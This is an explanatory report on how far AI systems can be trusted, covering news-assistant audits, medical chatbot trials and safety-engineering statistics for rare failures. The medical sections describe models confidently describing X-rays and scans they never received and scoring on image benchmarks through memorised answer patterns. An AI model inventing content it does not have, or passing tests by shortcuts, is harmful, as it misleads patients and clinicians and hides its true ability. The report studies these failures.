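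The audit counted problems out of a known total of answers, but its percentages are not error rates for everything people ask about the news. The broadcasters chose the questions and told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users wouldn't do. That instruction may have caused some of the problems with sources. The broadcasters' own journalists judged the answers, and broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. For someone who cares mainly about whether an answer is true, the 20% for accuracy is more relevant than the 45%.

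Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish readership-research organisation repeated the study and got similar results. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's top news in Quebec every day for a month. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, only 311 of the 839 links they gave him led to an actual article, and 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary. Checking a link is more objective than judging whether an answer has enough context, so the link figure is harder to attribute to a journalist's standards.

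All these results are old for a field that changes so quickly. In the BBC's part of the audit, the share of answers with significant problems fell within months, from 51% in its earlier study to 37%. Yet Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still relying on the previous October's audit in July 2026. By then, 10% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey cited in the same article were using chatbots for news. The audit doesn't show how often today's assistants mislead them.

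## Studies of language models in medical use

Researchers have tested language models in medicine with exam questions, with members of the public and in working clinics. The results depend heavily on who uses the model and how. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 95% of the time when researchers gave it a full written description of a patient. Members of the public who used it on the same cases named one only about a third of the time. But clinicians in Nairobi who had GPT-4o check their notes made fewer errors than colleagues who worked without it.

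### Removing or swapping the picture

Many medical benchmarks pair a multiple-choice question with an X-ray, a scan or a photograph. To check whether a high score shows that the model can read the pictures, testers can ask the same questions without them. If the score hardly changes, the pictures contributed little to it. The model may have picked up clues from the wording of the question or the options, or it may have seen the question in training.

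In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested six models on medical questions with and without the accompanying pictures. On questions from the medical journal NEJM, GPT-5 scored 81% with pictures and 68% without. On questions from JAMA, another medical journal, it scored 87% with pictures and 83% without.

Those results could mean that many of the questions don't need a picture, so the researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Guessing would score 20%, but GPT-5 got 38% right without the pictures. The researchers then also changed the answer options.

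| Answer options | GPT-5 with picture | GPT-5 without picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 38% |
| Same options in a new order | 71% | 32% |
| All four wrong options replaced with unrelated ones | 91% | 20% |

Without the picture, GPT-5 did no better than chance when the wrong options were replaced with ones from other questions. It had probably been relying on familiar combinations of options, since it should still have recognised the right answers if it had memorised them. With the picture, the same change made the questions easier, because unrelated options are easy to rule out.

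GPT-4o scored only 3% on these questions without the pictures because it usually refused to answer. A hospital would want a model to refuse when a scan is missing, even though refusing lowers its benchmark score.

The text and the picture usually support the same answer, so removing the picture doesn't show which one a model follows when it has both. To test this, the researchers took 40 questions and replaced the picture with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. A model that gives its old answer is not following the picture. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%, so both models still followed the new picture about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new pictures may also have been harder to read.

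*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal test at Stanford with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the pictures.

That ratio exaggerates the role of the text, because some of the right answers are luck. GPT-5.1 got 44% of a set of microscopy questions right without pictures and 62% with them, a ratio of 71%. The questions have five options, so 20 points of each score could come from guessing. Subtracting those points from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%. The paper also reports that every model gained less from the pictures than it had scored without them. Its results for Gemini 3 Pro don't fit this claim, because the model scored 32% on the microscopy questions without pictures and 69% with them, a gain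 of 37 points.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public training questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On unseen test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a model can read X-rays. But the small model was trained on more than half a million similar questions, so its success doesn't show that the other models ignored the X-rays.

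The researchers also tried to clean three benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models answered correctly without its picture. This left 240 of the 1,042 microscopy questions, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 62% to 15%. A score of 15% is worse than guessing, so it does not show that the model learned nothing from the pictures. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on about half of the questions, so the method deletes many questions because of lucky guesses. It also keeps questions where the text points to the wrong answer, which puts any model that uses the text at a disadvantage. The researchers recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the three models with one another.

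In another experiment, with more direct implications for clinics, they asked models 200 questions about pictures that did not exist, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" On average, the models confidently described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from missing scans and skin photographs, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. If an upload fails, a model like this could raise an urgent false alarm without anyone realising that it had no image. Gemini made a similar mistake when Josephina forgot to attach her PDF.

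Software can reduce this risk by checking that the image has arrived. The researchers also report that a heart-imaging system stopped inventing pictures when software compared each answer with what the model would say without the image. All the models in these tests now have successors, but upgrading isn't a dependable fix, because some newer versions in the study invented pictures more often than older ones.

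### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people without medical training. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and most relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined facing the scenario at home, chose an action, and listed the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

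| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 65% | 49% | 56% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 45% | under 45% | under 45% |

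People in the control group chose the right action about as often as people who used a model, but they were more likely to name a relevant condition. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

Some participants did not tell the model all the relevant symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. A model can hardly identify a condition if the user leaves out the symptom that distinguishes it from others.

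Information was also lost between the model's reply and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes of their own. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. This failure of robustness is dangerous because neither user could know that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

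The models' exam scores did not predict how well participants did when using them. In some scenarios, the models scored above 80% on exam questions about the conditions, but fewer than 20% of participants succeeded. Tests with simulated patients, played by another model, were not much better at predicting participants' results. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to those of the human participants.

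The participants were not ill, and someone describing their own pain might give more detail, or might panic and give less. The models also chose the right action only 56% of the time on their own, so bad advice explains part of the low score for actions. All three models date from 2024. GPT-5 and later models do better on medical questions, but scores on such questions did not predict how well people did in this trial, so it would take another trial with human users to show whether the newer models would help people more.

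### A chatbot's advice on emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai soon tested how well it judged the urgency of medical cases. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 scenarios, and three doctors decided how urgent each one was. The researchers then made 16 versions of each scenario by varying details such as the patient's race, access to transport, or whether someone played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers.

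ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians. The chatbot did well on cases of intermediate urgency. Both error rates matter, because a chatbot that told everyone to go to hospital would never miss an emergency but would be useless for deciding who needs to go.

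In the worst cases, the tool recommended an appointment within 24 to 48 hours for impending respiratory failure and for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Its suicide warnings appeared more consistently in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% figure rests on four of the 60 scenarios. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis. Each scenario had 16 versions, and 33 of the 64 answers were not urgent enough. The tool underestimated the asthma attacks in 28 of 32 answers (88%) and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%). Because these results differ so much, their average is a poor measure of how the tool handles emergencies in general. The figure excludes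 strokes and severe allergic reactions, which Ramaswamy said the tool handled well.

The original test also required the tool to choose one of four letters and did not allow it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic versions of the scenarios to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the format. The table shows how often the models' advice on the four emergencies was scored as not urgent enough.

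| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with clinical detail in a fixed layout | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

In the condition with a 50% failure rate, every answer counted as a miss was scored as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Most of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and often to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. The scale had no option for same-day care, so two judge models put this advice in the less urgent 24-to-48-hour category. The 50% failure rate therefore makes the advice look much less safe than it was. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers also questioned whether the asthma patient needed an emergency department at all.

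In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the letter format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of the 25 runs where it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it in all 25 runs where it could write freely. The researchers caution that each format produced a new answer, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

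This criticism doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is reliable. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product or examine its suicide warnings. They note that it made only one error on the basic versions of the four emergencies, but that result overstates its accuracy. Of the 16 versions of the asthma case described by symptoms alone, it got only the basic one right.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested how four newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max, respond to changes in a patient's story. All four still recognised urgency well, but emotional language cut GPT-5's score on the study's overall index by 39%. In 5 of 40 cases designed to test its response to contradictions, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgment that the other three kept.

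It is unclear how many people the failures found in ChatGPT Health affected. Mount Sinai reported that about 40 million people a day were using the tool within weeks of its launch, but *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* describes a release to a small group of early users. The larger number may include everyone who asks ChatGPT about health. The February results may also not apply to the current version.

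### Clinicians who receive warnings

Pairing a trained clinician with a language model doesn't automatically work well, even though a clinician should be better than a member of the public at giving the model the right facts and judging its answer. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

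The best evidence from everyday care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, automatically sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o at several points during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing but can reject its advice. AI Consult avoids one of the problems in Bean's trial because the model works from a professional's notes and nobody has to remember to consult it.

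Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, which can be a sign of a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a problem she would otherwise have missed. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to an AI decision support tool. A panel of 108 doctors then reviewed notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing who had used the tool. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

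The tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The improvement is valuable, but most errors remained.

OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the doctors who reviewed the notes. Employees of OpenAI and Penda wrote the paper. The blind review limits bias, but the reviewers saw only notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better record-keeping. Two doctors who reviewed the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

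The benefit depended on persuading clinicians to act on the warnings. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see them, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which may have been due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from at least 35% to 20%. Visits with the tool also took longer, a median of 16 minutes instead of 13.

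Penda's safety reports contained no case where the tool's advice caused harm. They included the death of an infant for whom the tool had issued several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. This happened early in the study, when the software did not display warnings reliably, so the clinician may not have seen them.

A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients more closely. From April to July 2025, 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. PATH (2025), a global health organisation, had announced the trial in March. Researchers from Kenya and the UK worked on it with Penda staff, and nobody who wrote the paper works for OpenAI.

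Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and one clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. That is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit is still possible.

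Independent experts again judged that clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. Few patients in either group had a treatment failure, which may be why better decisions did not measurably change outcomes. The researchers found no harm from the tool, but the trial was far too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

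The trial also provides some of the best evidence on how clinicians use a model's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it justified only 28% of the time.

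Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, partly because it was fast enough to respond during a visit. AI Consult can run on other models, and a newer one might detect problems that GPT-4o missed. But 92% of the red warnings were already sound, so a better model could improve them only a little. Larger benefits from the warnings would also require clinicians to respond to them better.

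## How much evidence a safety-critical role requires

The second Penda trial found no harm from AI Consult but was far too small to rule out rare harm. Any test of a safety-critical system has the same problem, because the rarer a failure has to be, the more trials it takes to show that it is rare enough. The most dangerous roles would require far more trials than anyone can run.

### Targets based on consequences

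Safety engineers decide how often they can accept a failure based on how much harm it would do. If one failure does a thousand times as much harm as another, it has to be a thousand times rarer to carry the same risk. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years, compared with 50 a year at a rate of one per million hours.

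IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic and programmable safety systems in many industries. It defines four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. Each level limits the chance that a rarely used system fails when needed, such as an emergency shutdown that a plant may need less than once a year, or the number of dangerous failures per hour for a system that controls a machine continuously.

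| Level | Rarely needed: chance of dangerous failure each time | Continuous or frequent use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

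Secondary sources sometimes leave out the unit. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, say that level 4 requires a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000. That is stricter than the standard's limit of 1 in 10,000 for a rarely needed system. It is much too lenient for a system in continuous use, because a rate just under 1 in 100,000 per hour reaches only level 1.

These limits apply to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the part that acts. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that engineers add up the hourly failure rates of all the components in the chain. Suppose a sensor, a controller and a valve each fail dangerously once in a billion hours, and a language model that decides when to close the valve makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours. However good the other parts are, the system then fails dangerously about once in 1,000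 hours and does not meet even level 1.

### The rule of three

A simple calculation gives the number of trials needed to support a claim about a failure rate. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

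p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three).

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

A single failure raises the number of trials required. With one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials.

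Most AI benchmarks are much smaller than this. A model that solved all 165 GAIA tasks in the Princeton study could still have a failure rate of 1.8%, and one that solved all 26 airline tasks could have a rate of about 11%. Even a perfect score on the 1,000 cases of RISEBench++ would show only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a mistake.

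Repeating the same tasks doesn't fully solve this. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 results, but for a model like Gap, which always passes or always fails a given task, they contain no more information than the first 26.

The trials also have to resemble the work the model will do. GPT-5.2 computed 15,876 products correctly in Sato's test. If those were a random sample of all multiplications, they would suggest a failure rate below 1 in 5,000, but the model failed once the numbers got slightly larger.

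Finally, someone has to notice each failure. If a judge model misses half of them, 3,000 trials with no detected failures only show that the true failure rate is below 1 in 500. People can't check every result by hand at that scale, and the judge models described earlier disagree with people too often to replace them.

### Errors over many steps

An agent that takes many steps has more chances to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or 37%. For the whole task to succeed 99.9% of the time, each step has to succeed 99.999% of the time.

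Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the number of steps, H, that a model can complete with overall success rate s when each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% overall success | Steps at 99.9% overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 10 |
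| 99.999% | 69,314 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues find this formula encouraging because raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a benchmark but makes the tasks a model can complete half the time ten times as long. For a safety-critical role, the last column matters more. If a model completes 693-step tasks half the time, it can be trusted only with one-step tasks when the required success rate is 99.9%.

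The formula assumes that the success rate per step stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. To test the first assumption, the researchers designed a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

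Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the seven models in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Per-turn accuracy also fell as the task went on, so the models did worse than a constant error rate would predict.

The researchers edited the record of earlier turns and found two reasons why accuracy falls as turns accumulate. When they filled the record with correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which shows that a long record itself lowers accuracy. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, because a record full of mistakes makes another mistake a more likely continuation. Larger models were less affected by long records, but earlier errors still lowered their accuracy.

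This changed when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. They were then just as accurate at turn 100 even when every previous answer in the record was wrong. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 steps. Even that low rate would give it 99.9% success over only about ten steps. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better.

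The second assumption is often too pessimistic, because agents can correct themselves. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but repairs 90% of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. Coding agents benefit from this when a failed test shows them what to fix. However, Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to check their own answers didn't fully prevent earlier errors from causing new ones. Correction also works only when the agent can undo the mistake, so it would not help after an agent has sent a payment or given a patient the wrong drug.

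Long tasks can also succeed more often than the simple calculation suggests when some tasks are harder than others. If half of all tasks never cause errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average success rate is still 99% per step. But 57% of 100-step tasks succeed, not 37%, because the errors are concentrated in half of them. The 37% figure is therefore a useful warning about long tasks, but it can't replace testing an agent on complete tasks.

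### Redundancy and common-cause failure

Engineers rarely rely on one component to meet a strict target, so they add others that can catch its failures. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. But if the second check misses half of the errors that the first one misses, both miss 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%. Adding the second check then only halves the rate of missed errors, instead of reducing it to a tenth.

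Safeguards that share a weakness can all fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, a clinic might have three language models read an X-ray and take the majority answer, but all three might describe an image they never received if the upload failed. A program that checks whether the file arrived would help more than the second and third models.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this problem. At the time, some engineers proposed having separate teams write versions of a critical program and letting the versions vote, on the assumption that the teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked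 from the same specification and could not discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

In a million further tests, six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

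Many of the shared faults came from natural misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version contained several that also occurred in others.

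Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered one application and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. It showed that engineers can't calculate the reliability of a multi-version system by assuming that its versions fail independently, but it did not conclude that using several versions is useless. Butler and Finelli (1993) report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that other experiments later confirmed the finding.

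N-version programming has become attractive again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. But language models learn from similar material, so they have more in common with one another than students at two universities do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are highly accurate or share a developer or basic architecture. An operator who picks the two best models to check each other may therefore pick two that make similar mistakes.

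Combining models can help less when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote discards a right answer that only a few models give. Including weaker models explains part of the vote's poor result, but even if 15 models were each right only 70% of the time, their majority would be right 95% of the time if their errors were independent.

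Judge models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this to an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more helps little, because at this correlation even 100 judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. If two checks each missed 10% of errors and had the same correlation, 2.9% of errors would get past both, compared with 1% if the checks were independent. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making such decisions and found that their errors were also correlated.

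Redundancy works best when the checks are of different kinds and the system has a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the signals turn red if the programs disagree. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between the two programs that control the slats and flaps disconnects the system, and the crew can land safely with backup procedures. Neither system needs to determine which program is right. A dangerous error gets through only if both programs make it, which a shared fault can still cause. Many tasks have no such safe state. If two models disagree about treating a patient who is deteriorating quickly, waiting for a person to decide may harm the patient.

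### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test the most critical software directly. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

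Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't avoid the problem. In one set of experiments that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Even if each later repair reduced the rate by the same proportion, as they assumed, the program would have needed 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years.

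Redundancy gets around this problem only if the components fail independently, because testers could then measure moderately reliable components and multiply their failure rates. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, run once a second, and vote on the result. If their failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they aren't, it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours.

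Testing can't establish independence at this level either. Butler and Finelli describe two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. If an engineer concluded from this that the versions were independent, the calculated failure rate would be hundreds of times too low. Pan and colleagues likewise advise engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of AI agents without evidence that the agents fail independently.

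Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and that before the test every failure rate seemed equally plausible. The chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is:

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. A tester can be 99.9% sure of only one more hour without failure. Strong evidence from other sources, such as a mathematical proof about the program, would improve these odds, but a long record without failures can't do so by itself.

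According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at level 4, while another part states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Engineers therefore also rely on how they designed a system, reviews of its code and sometimes formal proofs. These methods transfer poorly to a language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than code that someone wrote, and no exact specification defines a correct answer to an open-ended request.

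Language models can be tested in much less time than Butler and Finelli's enormous test times, which apply to systems that respond many times a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet the one-in-a-billion target after only 1.3 years of testing. Language models are slower than that, but a company can run thousands of copies at once and test them on a year's worth of questions in a day. A target of one failure in 100,000 uses is therefore feasible to test if a program can check the answers. Finding 300,000 realistic cases with known answers is harder than running the tests.

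### The miles needed to prove that a car is safe

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

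A car as safe as the average human driver would probably fail this test. Average drivers would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles, so such a car would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance. One death wouldn't show that the car is worse than a person, but it would raise the distance needed to show that it is no worse to about 435 million miles.

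The standard is also less strict than aviation's. At an average of 25 miles an hour, human driving results in about one death per 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times aviation's target rate for catastrophic failures. Society accepts this rate from human drivers, but a new technology that only matched it might not satisfy passengers or regulators.

Developers can gather evidence faster by counting less serious events. If human drivers had an injury crash once every million miles, 3 million miles without one would show that a self-driving car does no worse on injuries. This is a sensible first step, but using it to predict deaths assumes that the ratio of minor to fatal crashes is the same for self-driving cars as for human drivers. A self-driving car could avoid almost all low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault that causes a fatal crash on a motorway.

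Disengagements, when a test car leaves autonomous mode, are even more frequent. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of them, which Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported from public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Some companies drove much further than others, so ranking them by total disengagements would have given a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile. Per mile, disengagements became less frequent for Cruise and Pony AI, but showed no clear trend for Waymo or Zoox.

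Waymo's disengagement figures suggested a slight improvement only until the researchers corrected for extra variation. The monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements occurred independently at a steadily changing rate, and after the correction, the trend could easily have been due to chance. The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent. If failures cluster, for example on a few foggy days, millions of failure-free miles in good weather provide much less evidence than the total suggests.

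### Updates and changing inputs

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same from the first trial to the last. The draft of IEC 61508 (IEC, 1997) requires engineers to assess how a proposed change to the system could affect safety before anyone authorises it. If the change would affect safety, they must return to an earlier stage of development and repeat all the later ones, including the relevant tests.

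Frequent updates make it hard to collect enough evidence about any one version. Suppose a company's cars drive 20 million miles between software updates. If none of that driving causes a death, the rule of three shows only that the current version causes fewer than 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. The company can add the miles from earlier versions only if it has good reason to believe that the updates didn't make the cars more dangerous.

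In conventional software, engineers can sometimes show that earlier test results still apply after a change by tracing which parts of the program it affects. Retraining a language model can alter its behaviour on any request, including ones unrelated to the intended improvement. In Asadi and colleagues' study, for instance, some newer models made up the contents of missing pictures more often than the models they replaced. Old results are still useful because successive models often share strengths and weaknesses, but nobody knows how many trials of the old model provide as much evidence as one trial of the new model.

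An operator can avoid some of this by keeping a fixed version of the model and testing a new one before switching. But Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim holds only for the exact configuration tested, so changing the prompt, the tools or the documents the model searches also calls for new tests of whatever the change affects.

Even an unchanged system can become less reliable when its users or their requests change. A model might fail on one in 10,000 familiar requests but on one in ten requests of a new kind. If the new kind grows from nothing to 1% of all requests, the overall failure rate rises elevenfold, to about 1 in 900. A hospital's requests could change in this way when a new disease arrives or when it starts treating children as well as adults.

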